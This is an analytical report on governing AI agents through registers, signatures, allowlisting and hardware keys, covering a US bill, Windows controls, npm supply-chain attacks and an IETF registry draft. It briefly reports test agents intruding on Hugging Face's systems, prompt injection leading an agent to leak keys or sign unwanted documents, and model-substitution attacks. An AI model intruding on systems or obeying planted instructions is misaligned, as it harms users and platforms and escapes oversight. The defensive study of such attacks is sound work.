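This limitation matters because many agents would not need the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that takes over a user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. The bill instead assumes that agents will enter by a separate "door", where the platform can impose security requirements and revoke access. Section 3(d)(1) ties the duty to register to the use of that interface, so an agent that logs in with its owner's password may never have to register.

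Section 3(f)(1) would probably still let a platform refuse such an agent, because the definition of a custodial user agent covers any software the user has authorised, registered or not. The platform would first have to detect the agent, which it could try to do by looking for unnaturally fast clicking or asking for confirmation on the owner's phone before a purchase. Stricter checks would catch more agents but annoy customers, and an owner can approve a phone prompt for an agent's purchase as easily as for their own.

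A provider therefore has a choice, and it will tend to register only if

value of the official interface − cost of the duties > value of entering as the user

The official interface is valuable because it comes with documentation, advance notice of changes and a right of appeal, whereas an agent working through a browser may break whenever the site changes its layout. The market is also large. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that 23 percent of Americans had bought something using AI in a 30-day period, according to CyberScoop.

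The duties would cost some providers more than others. A company that charges a subscription gives up little by agreeing not to use customers' data for advertising, but one that offers its agent free and earns its money from that data would lose its income. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain such business models. The providers whose conduct the bill most aims to change therefore have the most to gain from not registering. The bill would probably work well for established vendors, which have reputations to protect and want reliable access. For the others, its effect depends on how well platforms detect agents that come in as their users.

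The register would do even less about agents that are not shopping for a user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Senator Mark Warner cited the incident when presenting the bill, although the floor speech his office published that day does not mention it. Intruding agents do not need an official interface, so requiring registration to use one would not have kept them out. The firm sees a use for the bill's security standards and its power to revoke access, but asks whether mandatory interfaces would give attackers more to attack.

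### Auditing, loyalty and the FTC

Goodman argues that the technology to govern agents as the bill specifies does not exist yet, and she reads the decision to publish a discussion draft as a tacit admission of this. Her main example is record-keeping. A useful audit trail would show what an agent did and why, and could reveal that it was secretly working for the platform. But Goodman writes that agents cannot yet reliably explain their own reasoning, and that when several agents interact, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible.

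Section 3(g)(1)(E) of the AI AGENT Act requires records of "actions taken on the user's behalf" but does not mention the agent's reasons for them. Ordinary software can log these actions, and an auditor could compare the log with the platform's own record of each order. Current technology can also check whether a provider is on the register.

Goodman's objection is stronger against the duty of loyalty. Goodman expects honest mistakes to be hard to separate from self-dealing. If an agent books a more expensive hotel than necessary, it may have misjudged what its user wanted or favoured a hotel that pays its provider, and a list of actions may not show which. The register could therefore control which agents get access well before it could show much about how they behave. Consumers may not see the difference, because Warner's office describes it as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents"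 even though a provider may be able to join by vouching for itself.

Goodman does not think the missing technology is fatal to the bill, since law can push a field to develop auditing methods if the institution behind it is strong enough. The bill therefore depends heavily on the FTC. But in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and Goodman thinks some of the bill's provisions, especially the registration requirement, may assume more independence than the FTC still has.

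The FTC could cut a company off from the country's largest platforms by removing it from the register, and a politically directed FTC could use that power to punish a critic or protect a friend. Any register that controls access to a valuable market carries this risk. Independent certifiers are a partial safeguard, but the FTC chooses them and certification creates only a presumption. The draft lets a provider appeal to the FTC when a platform refuses it on security grounds, but sets out no appeal against removal by the FTC itself. A removed provider would have to rely on the agency's own procedures and the ordinary courts.

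Platforms could also resist. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to work with outside services, and Goodman notes that this requirement has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

Registration would at least give an injured customer a company to pursue, but the bill leaves open who would pay. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it has no rule on when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or on how users, sellers, platforms and providers would share the loss if an authenticated agent acted without authority. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Section 4(g) of the draft would have a working group of financial regulators and other agencies develop proposals on harm from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Existing law may cover some cases in the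 meantime. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece, Zweifel-Keegan writes that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

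## Signed software inside organisations: Windows and internal agent registers

Under Warner's bill, a shop that receives an unsigned request cannot tell whether it came from a customer or a customer's agent. But an employer owns the laptops, issues the accounts and runs the network, so it can block an unregistered agent both when someone tries to start it and when it requests company data. If a firm cannot enforce a register under these conditions, a government is unlikely to enforce one on machines it does not control.

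On the laptop, the check is application allowlisting, which lets a computer run only software that an administrator has approved. The main Windows tool for this is App Control for Business, formerly called Windows Defender Application Control. It treats AI agents like any other program.

### From policy to refusal

The administrator writes a policy, a set of rules that Windows applies when code starts. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, a new policy covers only drivers and other kernel code until the administrator switches on an option that extends it to ordinary programs and scripts. It also starts in audit mode, in which Windows lets everything run and logs whatever the policy would have blocked. Microsoft recommends this as a trial period, so that the administrator can add missing programs before enforcing the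 policy. A firm that never leaves audit mode logs its unregistered agents but does not stop them.

Each allow rule has to identify the software somehow. A hash rule names one exact file, so every update needs a new rule. A signer rule relies on the certificates behind the signature instead. For the purchasing agent, the best choice is probably the level Microsoft calls FilePublisher, which allows a validly signed file when

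issuer = A, and company = C, and file name = N, and version ≥ v

where A is the certificate authority that vouches for the vendor. This removes the chore of adding a new reference value for every weekly release, because version 3.3 satisfies the same rule as version 3.2. If version 3.2 turns out to have a flaw, the administrator can raise v. The drawback is that the firm accepts future versions unseen, including any that an intruder signs with the vendor's stolen key.

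Signer rules work only with RSA signatures, not with the elliptic-curve signatures that many newer systems use. An administrator therefore could not build these rules directly from a register of vendors' elliptic-curve keys, and would have to use hashes instead or ask the vendor for a second signature that uses RSA.

When an employee starts a program, Windows works through the policy in the order set out in Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* and stops at the first match:

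1. If a deny rule matches, Windows blocks the file.
2. If an allow rule matches, the file runs.
3. If the file carries a mark from an approved installation tool or from Microsoft's reputation service, it runs, provided the policy accepts such marks.
4. If the policy permits a fresh reputation check and the service rates the file safe, it runs.
5. Windows blocks everything else.

Blocking everything the policy does not allow suits a register well, because the firm can stop an agent without knowing it exists. But the reputation service assesses whether a file is safe, so it could allow a popular agent that is not on the firm's register. A firm that wants the policy to enforce registration would have to do without the reputation service and write more rules by hand.

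Once a file has passed, Windows marks it and reuses the result until the policies change. If the administrator withdraws an agent's rule, the change should therefore take effect the next time someone starts the agent. However, Windows treats programs signed with revoked certificates as unsigned only if the administrator has selected that option.

App Control logs an event each time it refuses to run a file, and another for each signature on that file. Microsoft's *Querying App Control events centrally using Advanced hunting* describes how to search these events from one place. The searchable events also include files that ran because of their reputation or the tool that installed them, so an administrator can look for agents that ran without a rule of their own.

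Microsoft's example of a good candidate for application control is a department whose servers run a known set of programs. The administrator builds a reference server, scans it, allows the publishers found there, adds a hash rule for the one unsigned in-house application, and enforces the policy after a period in audit mode. Software developers are much harder to cover because they constantly build and run new unsigned files. They are also probably among the first people in a firm to try a coding agent.

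### Microsoft's signing rule and its registers

Windows does not generally require desktop programs to be signed, so an allowlist protects only the firms that set one up. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) requires agents that "integrate with Windows" to be signed by a trusted source, so those that misbehave can be revoked and blocked.

The rule applies only to agents that use new Windows features, including a separate user account for the agent and a contained workspace where it can click and type while the employee does something else. Microsoft introduced these features with Copilot Actions, its own experimental agent, which is off until the user enables it. An agent that works through the employee's ordinary account and doesn't use these features appears to fall outside the rule.

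The separate account is useful for accountability even without a register, because Windows can tell what the agent did from what the employee did.

Microsoft also has a Windows on-device agent registry, which lists the connectors that agents use rather than the agents themselves. Connectors let an agent reach files, applications or outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to tools. By default, the registry exposes only connectors that are properly packaged and signed, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). Microsoft's *MCP server overview* adds that connectors without a Windows package identity are excluded unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

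Connectors that meet the standard run in a separate Windows session under an agent account, according to Microsoft's *MCP containment*. Administrators can decide which agents may use which connectors and can log the traffic between them, though Microsoft still labels the registry as prerelease. The registry gives a company good control over agents that get their tools through it, but an agent that brings its own tools does not need it.

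Agent 365, a separate Microsoft product, comes closest to a company-wide agent register. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by 17 November 2026, six months after its launch, according to Microsoft (2026). An entry can show what an agent is, where it was built, who owns it and which tools it uses. Once a firm connects an outside platform such as Salesforce or Databricks, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the register. The copied agents get entries whether or not anyone has reviewed them, so the 50 million figure measures how many agents firms can see.

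Agent 365 finds agents on employees' own machines by recognising known types. At the launch, Microsoft (2026) began with one widely used agent, OpenClaw, and offered to block "common ways" in which it runs. By November, administrators could find 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 65 planned, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a Dark Reading report. Discovery through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, is likewise limited to "supported" agents (Microsoft, *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, 2026). An agent that nobody has added to the list of types therefore goes unnoticed, whereas an allowlist would block it.

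### Four agents in one office

Suppose the firm with the purchasing agent enforces an App Control policy and uses Agent 365. Someone in accounts has downloaded a desktop agent without asking. A colleague in logistics has written a script that sends tasks to an AI model and acts on the answers. A sales manager has signed up for an agent that runs on an outside company's servers.

| Agent | App Control at launch | Agent 365 | Company login |
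|---|---|---|---|
| Approved purchasing agent | Runs under its allow rule | Has an entry and an owner | Has its own identity |
| Unapproved desktop agent | Blocked, unless reputation or a broad rule admits it | Found if it is a supported type | Laptop can lose access to company data (preview) |
| Script run by an approved program | Depends on the program | Found if it is a supported type | Works with whatever login the script holds |
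| Agent hosted outside | Nothing to check | Found if the firm has connected that platform | Refused unless someone lends it a login |

Allowlisting works best for desktop agents, and when it misses one, the most likely reason is a rule that is too broad. To save work, administrators can allow everything a given publisher signs. If that publisher later releases a desktop agent, it can run on every laptop in the organisation without anyone having registered it.

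Windows checks the program that reads a script, and that program then has to check the script itself. PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, does this. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, PowerShell 7.3 and later query Windows about each script file, then run it, block it, or run it in a restricted mode that prevents arbitrary code. Version 5.1 cannot block scripts this way and runs unapproved ones in the restricted mode. An unregistered script may therefore still run, but with fewer powers.

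Other programs that run scripts may not check App Control policy at all. Microsoft's description of script enforcement lists PowerShell, the two Windows script hosts, HTML applications and an XML component, but not Python or Node.js, which developers use to write many agents. A firm that allows either one cannot count on App Control to distinguish a registered agent from any other script, so it would do better to limit these programs to the staff who need them.

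The hosted agent never starts on the laptop, so no launch check can detect it. If the sales manager only pastes text into the agent's website, the firm's login service does not detect it either. The firm can check the agent when it requests access to something the firm controls.

### Accounts and keys only for registered agents

A firm's mail, files and ordering system normally require a login, so the firm can make registration a condition for getting one. For example, the head of purchasing asks to register an ordering agent, and an administrator records who owns it and what it needs. The login service then creates an identity for the agent, separate from the head of purchasing's, with access only to the stock and ordering systems. Each system checks that identity when the agent connects. When the firm ends the registration, the login service stops accepting the identity, and the agent loses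 access wherever it runs.

This check works on hosted agents and scripts as well as desktop programs, because it does not depend on which program started or where it runs. Microsoft now gives agents on connected platforms an identity in Entra, its login service for companies. Microsoft was due to complete support for the announced platforms, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in December 2026. Some connections no longer need a stored key that a thief could copy. Security teams can restrict a risky agent without restricting the employee's own access.

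A preview feature links the login to the state of the laptop. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) describes how Intune marks a device as noncompliant when it finds an unapproved agent, and Entra then blocks the device from company data. The employee in accounts would have a strong reason to remove the desktop agent, since they would lose access to their work if they kept it. The device becomes noncompliant when an app that the firm has restricted is installed, according to KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* (2026). The firm therefore has to name the app first, and a home-made script may never count as an installed app.

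The weak point, as in Estonia and under Warner's bill, is an agent that logs in as its user. A firm can reduce this risk by accepting logins only from compliant company devices, which would block a hosted agent that connects from someone else's server. It would not block an agent that works inside the employee's browser on a company laptop. Catching that agent requires the launch check, so each check catches some agents that the other misses.

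Old credentials are a more tedious problem, because an unregistered agent can use any it finds until someone withdraws them. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, cite figures showing that machine identities, such as service accounts and API keys, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. They favour granting access for one task at a time and removing it automatically afterwards, so that agents hold no standing credentials. A firm could start with its payment and ordering systems, where a stray key does the most damage, and deal with the rest over several years.

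All these checks also assume that the firm controls its administrator accounts. An intruder with one of these accounts could add an agent to the register or rewrite the allowlist. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The tests had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. App Control offers partial protection because an administrator can require the policy itself to be signed. Changing it then requires a key that the current policy trusts, which the firm can keep off the network.

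### A simulated test of the identity check

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much an identity check adds when agents receive requests from outside. They simulated eight universities, each with five AI agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and contact with other institutions. Every request passed through a checkpoint outside the AI model, and they switched on its checks one at a time.

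The researchers tested 14 types of attack, running most types 75 times (five wordings on five models, three times each). Five AI models then voted on whether the agents had stopped each attack. In the simplest attack, an outsider with no account asked for a student's grades. With no defence, the agents stopped this 20 percent of the time, and only because the model happened to refuse. Once the checkpoint required a signature from a known key, it stopped every attempt.

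The later checks dealt with attackers who had some kind of credential. Checking certificates stopped every request whose certificate came from an authority outside the group, up from 56 percent. Comparing the running model with the approved one stopped every attack that secretly replaced the model, up from none. Across all 14 types of attack, the share stopped rose from 43 to 84 percent. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92 percent against 91), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

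The replaced model is the most interesting case for a register. The substitute did its job, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap, and the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. An identity check alone would have let it through every time, as Estonia's code would. If the register entry records the approved model, the checkpoint can compare it with the model actually running.

Registered agents could still be manipulated. Attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read failed about half the time, 51 percent with the checks and 52 percent without them. Results for attacks that no check targeted varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs for no clear reason, so small differences mean little.

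The 100 percent figure for outsiders follows almost directly from the design, because outsiders must fail if every request meets a checkpoint that refuses requests without a key. The experiment shows that the code does this reliably, and that relying on the model's own judgement is a poor substitute. It cannot show whether a real firm would route every request through such a checkpoint, whether staff would lend out keys, or how quickly an administrator would withdraw a stolen one. Nguyen and Husain's system does not itself detect stolen private keys.

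Some of the simplifications also affect the numbers. All eight organisations ran in one process on one computer, so no signature crossed a network. The model check relied on the host's own report, so a compromised host could report the approved model while running another. The agents used small models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer models would probably refuse a different share of the undefended requests. Some trials without defences may also have scored an empty model reply, so the 20 percent figure is rough.

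### Keeping an agent's key in hardware

Many agents keep their keys in files that any program they use can read. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) cite the case of OpenClaw, which lost private keys in under five minutes after reading a malicious email. Their design, published in August, moves the key into a security chip or smart card that signs with it but never releases it. Only registered agents can open a session with the chip. Each session expires, allows a limited number of signatures and is tied to the user's original request.

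The chip cannot distinguish a signature request that the user wants from one that a registered agent makes because of instructions on a web page. Sambrook and Sovio therefore add checks before the chip signs. If the user knows in advance which document needs signing, they record its hash before the agent reads anything, and the system signs only that document. If the document does not exist yet, as when an agent writes new code, a person has to approve the signature.

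In tests with hidden instructions, attacks succeeded in 18.1 percent of 144 trials without these protections and in none with all of them. An AI judge that compared each request with the user's intention was much less reliable. It approved a substitute document with a plausible file name in all 60 trials, so Sambrook and Sovio do not rely on it for the guarantee. The design also assumes an intact operating system and an attacker who cannot physically tamper with the chip. Those assumptions are fairly safe on a managed office laptop, where the main drawback is that someone has to be available to approve whatever the agent could not specify in advance.

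## Signing failures of 2026: OpenAI's certificates and the TanStack packages

A firm whose Windows allowlist trusts a vendor's signature depends on how well that vendor protects its signing process. On 31 March 2026, malicious code ran inside the process that signed OpenAI's Mac applications, including its coding agent, Codex. On 11 May, attackers released 84 malicious versions of TanStack's open-source libraries with valid provenance attestations. The May attack also reached OpenAI, which had to replace its Mac signing certificate for the second time in five weeks.

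### Malicious code in OpenAI's signing process

Most programs include libraries, which are ready-made code that a build system downloads when assembling the program. On 31 March, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job in the company's Mac signing process downloaded and ran that version. The job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and the Atlas browser, and to the material OpenAI used to submit apps for Apple's approval.

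OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order and timing of the steps in the job. It found no tampering with its software and no malware signed in its name. It still treated the certificate as compromised, hired an outside forensics firm and released new versions of its Mac apps signed with a new certificate.

This caution makes sense because copying a key leaves the original in place. *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID*, a guide by the Apple support engineer Quinn, warns that anyone with a developer's certificate and private key can sign code as that developer. A Mac could not tell that signature from a genuine one, and OpenAI might learn of a fake app only when someone came across it, so the lack of known misuse in early April was weak evidence that nobody had the key.

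### Why the certificate stayed valid until 8 May

OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April but did not plan to revoke the old certificate fully until 8 May, 38 days after the malicious code ran. It could afford to wait because Apple checks Mac software in two ways. A developer who distributes an app outside Apple's store signs it with a certificate from Apple, then submits the finished app to Apple for approval, which Apple calls notarization. Apple's *Developer ID* explains that the signature and the approval together let macOS verify that an app is not known malware and that nobody has tampered with it. Roughly, macOS opens a newly downloaded app without objection if

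signature valid, and certificate not revoked, and app notarized by Apple

By 10 April, no one could get Apple to notarize new software under the old certificate. Genuine copies of Codex were already notarized and kept working. A fake signed with a copied key would have had a valid signature but no notarization, so macOS would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning.

| Period | Genuine older copy of Codex | Fake signed with a copied key |
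|---|---|---|
| Before the stop on new approvals | Runs | Could run if Apple notarized it |
| From the stop until 8 May | Runs | Blocked unless the user overrides |
| After revocation | Blocked | Blocked |

The first row was the dangerous period. OpenAI reviewed every approval Apple had given with the exposed material and found only those it expected.

Revoking the certificate at once would have blocked fakes more firmly, but it would also have disabled honest users' software, because every genuine copy was signed with the same certificate. According to Apple's *Certificates*, people can still install and run apps signed with this type of certificate after it expires, but they can no longer install them after it is revoked. In the developer forum thread *Notarization Always Fails, Now Stuck at Max Certificates, Can't Delete*, an Apple engineer warns that revocation also stops existing products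 from running and that developers should use it only if a key is compromised. OpenAI gave users until 8 May to update and promised to revoke the certificate earlier if it saw any misuse.

Some users had not updated by the deadline, despite four weeks' notice. heise's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS warned them that the app contained malware and moved it to the trash, in some cases right after a restart. Users reported this with ChatGPT and Codex, and heise's editors saw it with Atlas. AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* points out that the apps were genuine and that reinstalling them fixed the problem. It adds that if OpenAI had not changed the certificate, criminals could have made fakes that looked entirely legitimate.

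A registrar of AI agents would face the same choice. The more people use an agent, the more damage a fake version could do, but also the more legitimate work stops when the registrar revokes the developer's key. A registrar will therefore most want to delay revocation for popular agents. Revocation is even more disruptive when an agent works unattended, since a purchasing agent that stops on a Friday evening may order nothing until somebody notices on Monday. Apple's separate approval reduced the disruption by letting it refuse new software while the old software kept running. A register that could only approve or revoke a developer as a whole could not do that.

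### Accurate attestations on malicious packages

TanStack publishes its libraries on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 11 May, three days after OpenAI's deadline, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware stole login credentials and spread to other packages that its victims maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages, including the official library for using models from the French AI company Mistral.

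Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's own signature shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded, so a thief's upload gets the same signature as the real developer's. On npm, a provenance attestation provides more evidence by naming the source repository, the exact version of the source and the automated process that built the package. Since July 2025, npm has generated one by default whenever a project uses "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts releases directly from the project's build system.

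The attestations on the malicious TanStack packages were valid and accurate. They listed GitHub's build machines, TanStack's own repository and its usual release process. The packages had come from a run of that process, but the attackers' code was running inside it. A customer who compared each of these details with TanStack's normal releases would have found nothing wrong.

### What the SLSA framework can and cannot do

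The standard for this kind of evidence is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how well a build process protects the software it produces. Some reports, including Unit 42's, described the malicious packages as having Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence one another and that build steps cannot access the key that signs the attestation.

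According to the project, a Level 3 platform would have prevented the TanStack attack. It says Level 2 has a narrower benefit, which is that an impostor who uploads a lookalike package from elsewhere cannot produce an attestation naming TanStack's repository. But Level 2 users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while Level 3 users trust the build platform instead. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 also means trusting whoever controls a shared build procedure, so the project says Level 3 shifts trust rather than eliminating it.

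The project acknowledges these limits. An attestation records what happened during a build, but customers still have to decide whether that was good enough. Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted process, no rule applied to the attestation can help, because the evidence is accurate. Isolation also doesn't establish that the source code isn't malicious, so a Level 3 platform that receives malicious source will build malicious software and attest to it.

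Later attacks have made this second limit more pressing. Unit 42 reports that on 1 June attackers released at least 32 malicious packages under a Red Hat name, again with valid provenance. Red Hat removed them and said in *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) that customers did not need to act. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August attackers released ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance.

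Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that in September a malicious version of an MCP server, one of the connectors that AI agents use, was the latest release for about 35 minutes. The version had a valid attestation that listed the attacker's own change to the source code. The security firm CloudSEK, which investigated, described the limitation: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." Better isolation between builds would not have stopped this release.

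The SLSA project recommends several additional checks. Its newer Source Track records whether somebody reviewed a change before it entered the source code, and a customer could refuse packages without such a record. Independent "rebuilders" can build a package again from the same source and compare the results. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, a package poisoned during the original build would not match. Rebuilding would have been a good test of the TanStack packages, but it would not catch malicious code that was already in the source.

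### Twenty minutes to detection

Outside researchers spotted the malicious TanStack packages about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack then marked the affected versions as unsafe and worked with npm to remove them. InfoQ reports that TanStack's own monitoring had not raised an alarm, and that TanStack thought the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. SLSA notes that both build runs behind the malicious releases failed, so an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught them within minutes.

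Twenty minutes is quick for a human investigation, but automated systems may install a new version as soon as it appears. Organisations can refuse any package version until it has been public for a minimum time. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), from Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer of the Node.js JavaScript system, argues that this rule could have spared OpenAI the Axios incident. A one-day wait would have kept out every TanStack version that researchers found in the first 20 minutes.

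The rule also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone examines new releases while everyone else waits. Researchers who scan packages professionally do this for popular libraries, but they may pay less attention to an obscure agent with a few dozen customers.

A register could apply the same rule to new versions of agents, perhaps with a faster route for security fixes that a second reviewer has checked.

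### OpenAI's second rotation

OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for packages after the Axios incident. But OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that two employees' computers had not yet received the new settings when the TanStack malware reached them. The attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and the company listed its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected. OpenAI does not say whether the attackers obtained the certificates.

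OpenAI responded much as it had in April. It replaced the certificates, blocked new approvals under the old ones, and scheduled the Mac certificate to be fully revoked on 12 June. It again found no malware signed in its name. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything, but Mac users who had updated for the 8 May deadline had to update again five weeks later.

OpenAI can afford to hire outside investigators and quickly release new apps on four platforms. A small agent vendor might take far longer to re-sign its software, or might not know that it needed to. Adventures in Nodeland makes a similar point about the first incident, which forced one of the industry's best-resourced companies to change its certificate.

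### What signatures made possible

Signing still helped OpenAI respond. The company could retire every copy signed with the old certificate, including those on the computers of people who never read its announcement. Apple's record of approvals also let OpenAI check whether anyone had used the exposed material to get an app notarized. If the software had been unsigned, Apple would have had no certificate to revoke and no reliable way to identify OpenAI's apps.

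Signed records also help investigators. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which distributes its software through the Python registry PyPI. The first malicious releases had valid attestations in a public log, so investigators knew they had come from the project's real release process. A later batch had no attestations, which showed it had arrived another way. Nesbitt acknowledges that helping investigators is clearly less than preventing the bad release.

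Adventures in Nodeland calls provenance "worse than useless" when an attacker has taken over a developer's identity, because it makes a malicious package look credible. That danger is real if customers treat a valid attestation as proof of safety, but smaller if they treat it as a record of origin. The Ultralytics investigation is good evidence that such a record is worth having.

The public log helps only with releases recorded in it, and someone who copies an ordinary signing key can sign software without leaving an entry. Apple's approval closes most of this gap because macOS blocks unapproved apps by default. An agent register could do the same by requiring services to refuse any version that the developer has not entered in a public log, even if its signature is valid.

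### A register that trusts its developers

Suppose a register lists developers and their public keys, and services admit any agent that a registered developer has signed. The register then inherits the security of every developer's build process, including the libraries each one downloads. If each of n developers has a chance p of a compromised release in a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

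1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an illustration, if each of 200 developers has a 1 percent chance of a signing failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 87 percent. For a firm that allows software from only five publishers, it is about 5 percent. A national register would have to accept many more developers than a single firm, and it could hardly refuse most of them.

The chances are not independent, because developers use the same libraries. This makes a year without trouble more likely, but when trouble comes it affects many developers at once, as it did on 11 May. The registrar might then have to decide about dozens of keys in an afternoon, each with honest customers who depend on it.

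Registering each release instead of each developer would limit some of this damage. The register would hold the hash of every approved version, so a service would refuse a fake signed with a copied key because its hash was not on the list. That would address OpenAI's worry about its certificate. It would not catch a version that attackers had altered during the build, since the developer would register the altered file in good faith. It would also bring back the work of updating the list every week, for every agent in the country.

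A person could also approve each release. npm introduced such an option in May, according to The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). The registry holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer confirms it with a second login factor. A maintainer who saw 84 versions waiting from a failed build would have had good reason to refuse them. Malicious code hidden in an ordinary update would be much harder to notice, and a developer who releases every day may soon approve updates without checking them.

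Few services could check all this evidence themselves. SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier examine the attestations for a package and its libraries, then publish one signed summary that others can rely on. An agent registrar could do this, so a small shop would need to check only the registrar's signature. However, a mistake by the registrar or the theft of its key would then affect every service that relied on it.

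The signing keys could be better protected. Quinn notes that some organisations require developers to keep the private key in a hardware token, much as Sambrook and Sovio's design does with agents' keys. If OpenAI's Mac key had been in one, the company would have had much less reason to fear that somebody had copied it, though malicious code in the signing process might still have used the token to sign something.

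## The Agent Identity Registry draft: identities tied to security chips

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Christopher Drake (2026), who runs an identity service for AI agents called 1id.com, proposes a worldwide register of agents built on keys kept in hardware. An entry at the top levels requires a physical security chip, and each chip can support only one entry, so someone who wanted a thousand fake agents at those levels would need a thousand chips.

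The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Version 05, dated 27 October 2026, is Drake's individual working paper and expires on 30 April 2027. The IETF has not adopted it or put it on a path to publication. Drake also has a commercial interest in the proposal through 1id.com, a registrar of the kind it describes. Basic registration would be free, but registrars could sell readable names.

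### Roles borrowed from domain names

Drake copies the structure of the internet's domain name system, which separates the body that sets policy from the companies that keep the databases and those that sell names. A governance authority would accredit the other organisations and keep a list of chip manufacturers whose certificates are accepted. A registry operator would run the database. Competing registrars would check each agent's evidence and issue its credentials. Relying parties would decide whether to admit the agent.

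The draft calls for a single registry operator, because a chip could otherwise get a separate identity from each registry. Everyone would then depend on one organisation, so the draft requires protected copies of the data from which a successor could restore the service. The governance authority has not been set up yet, and the draft provides for an interim operator until it is.

Each agent receives a permanent identifier made of 20 consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. The identifier has no vowels or digits, so it can't spell a word or resemble a phone number, and nobody gains by registering in bulk to get attractive ones. The registry entry also records the agent's status, its current registrar, its enrolment date and the chips or keys its identity is tied to.

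The registry entry does not record who is answerable for the agent. Drake bars operators' contact details from the entry, and the design allows for a human operator but does not require one. A registrar may hold contact details, either by choice or because it is required to collect them. A government that wanted a responsible person or company behind every agent would therefore have to require registrars, including any based abroad, to record one.

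### How a laptop's chip gets an identity

Suppose the firm with the purchasing agent wants to register it using the laptop's TPM. Every TPM contains a secret seed, from which it derives an endorsement key. The manufacturer certifies the public half of that key. Enrolment then proceeds as follows:

1. The laptop sends the registrar the manufacturer's certificate. The registrar checks that it leads back to a manufacturer on the approved list, and refuses the top tier to any TPM it knows to be virtual, meaning one simulated in software.
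2. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the registrar tests whether the chip is present. It encrypts a random secret with the endorsement public key, and only the chip with the private half can recover it. The registrar and the chip combine the secret with two nonces to compute the same session key K.
3. The registrar sends two commands, which make the chip derive its endorsement key again and create an attestation key. The chip returns each result with a code, HMAC(K, result), a keyed hash that nobody can compute without K. The registrar checks both codes and confirms that the endorsement key matches the certificate.
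4. The registrar computes a fingerprint, H(endorsement public key), and sends it to the registry operator. The operator rejects it if the chip already backs another identity or has enrolled with a different attestation key.
5. The operator creates the identifier and the entry.

Until step 3 succeeds, the registrar has only the applicant's word that the attestation key is inside the chip. A signature made with the key would not prove where the key is held, because ordinary software can also hold a key and sign with it.

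The fingerprint always comes from one specified type of key. A TPM often has several certified keys for different algorithms, and if registrars accepted any of them, one chip could obtain several identities. Drake hashes the key rather than the certificate because a manufacturer may issue a new certificate for the same key.

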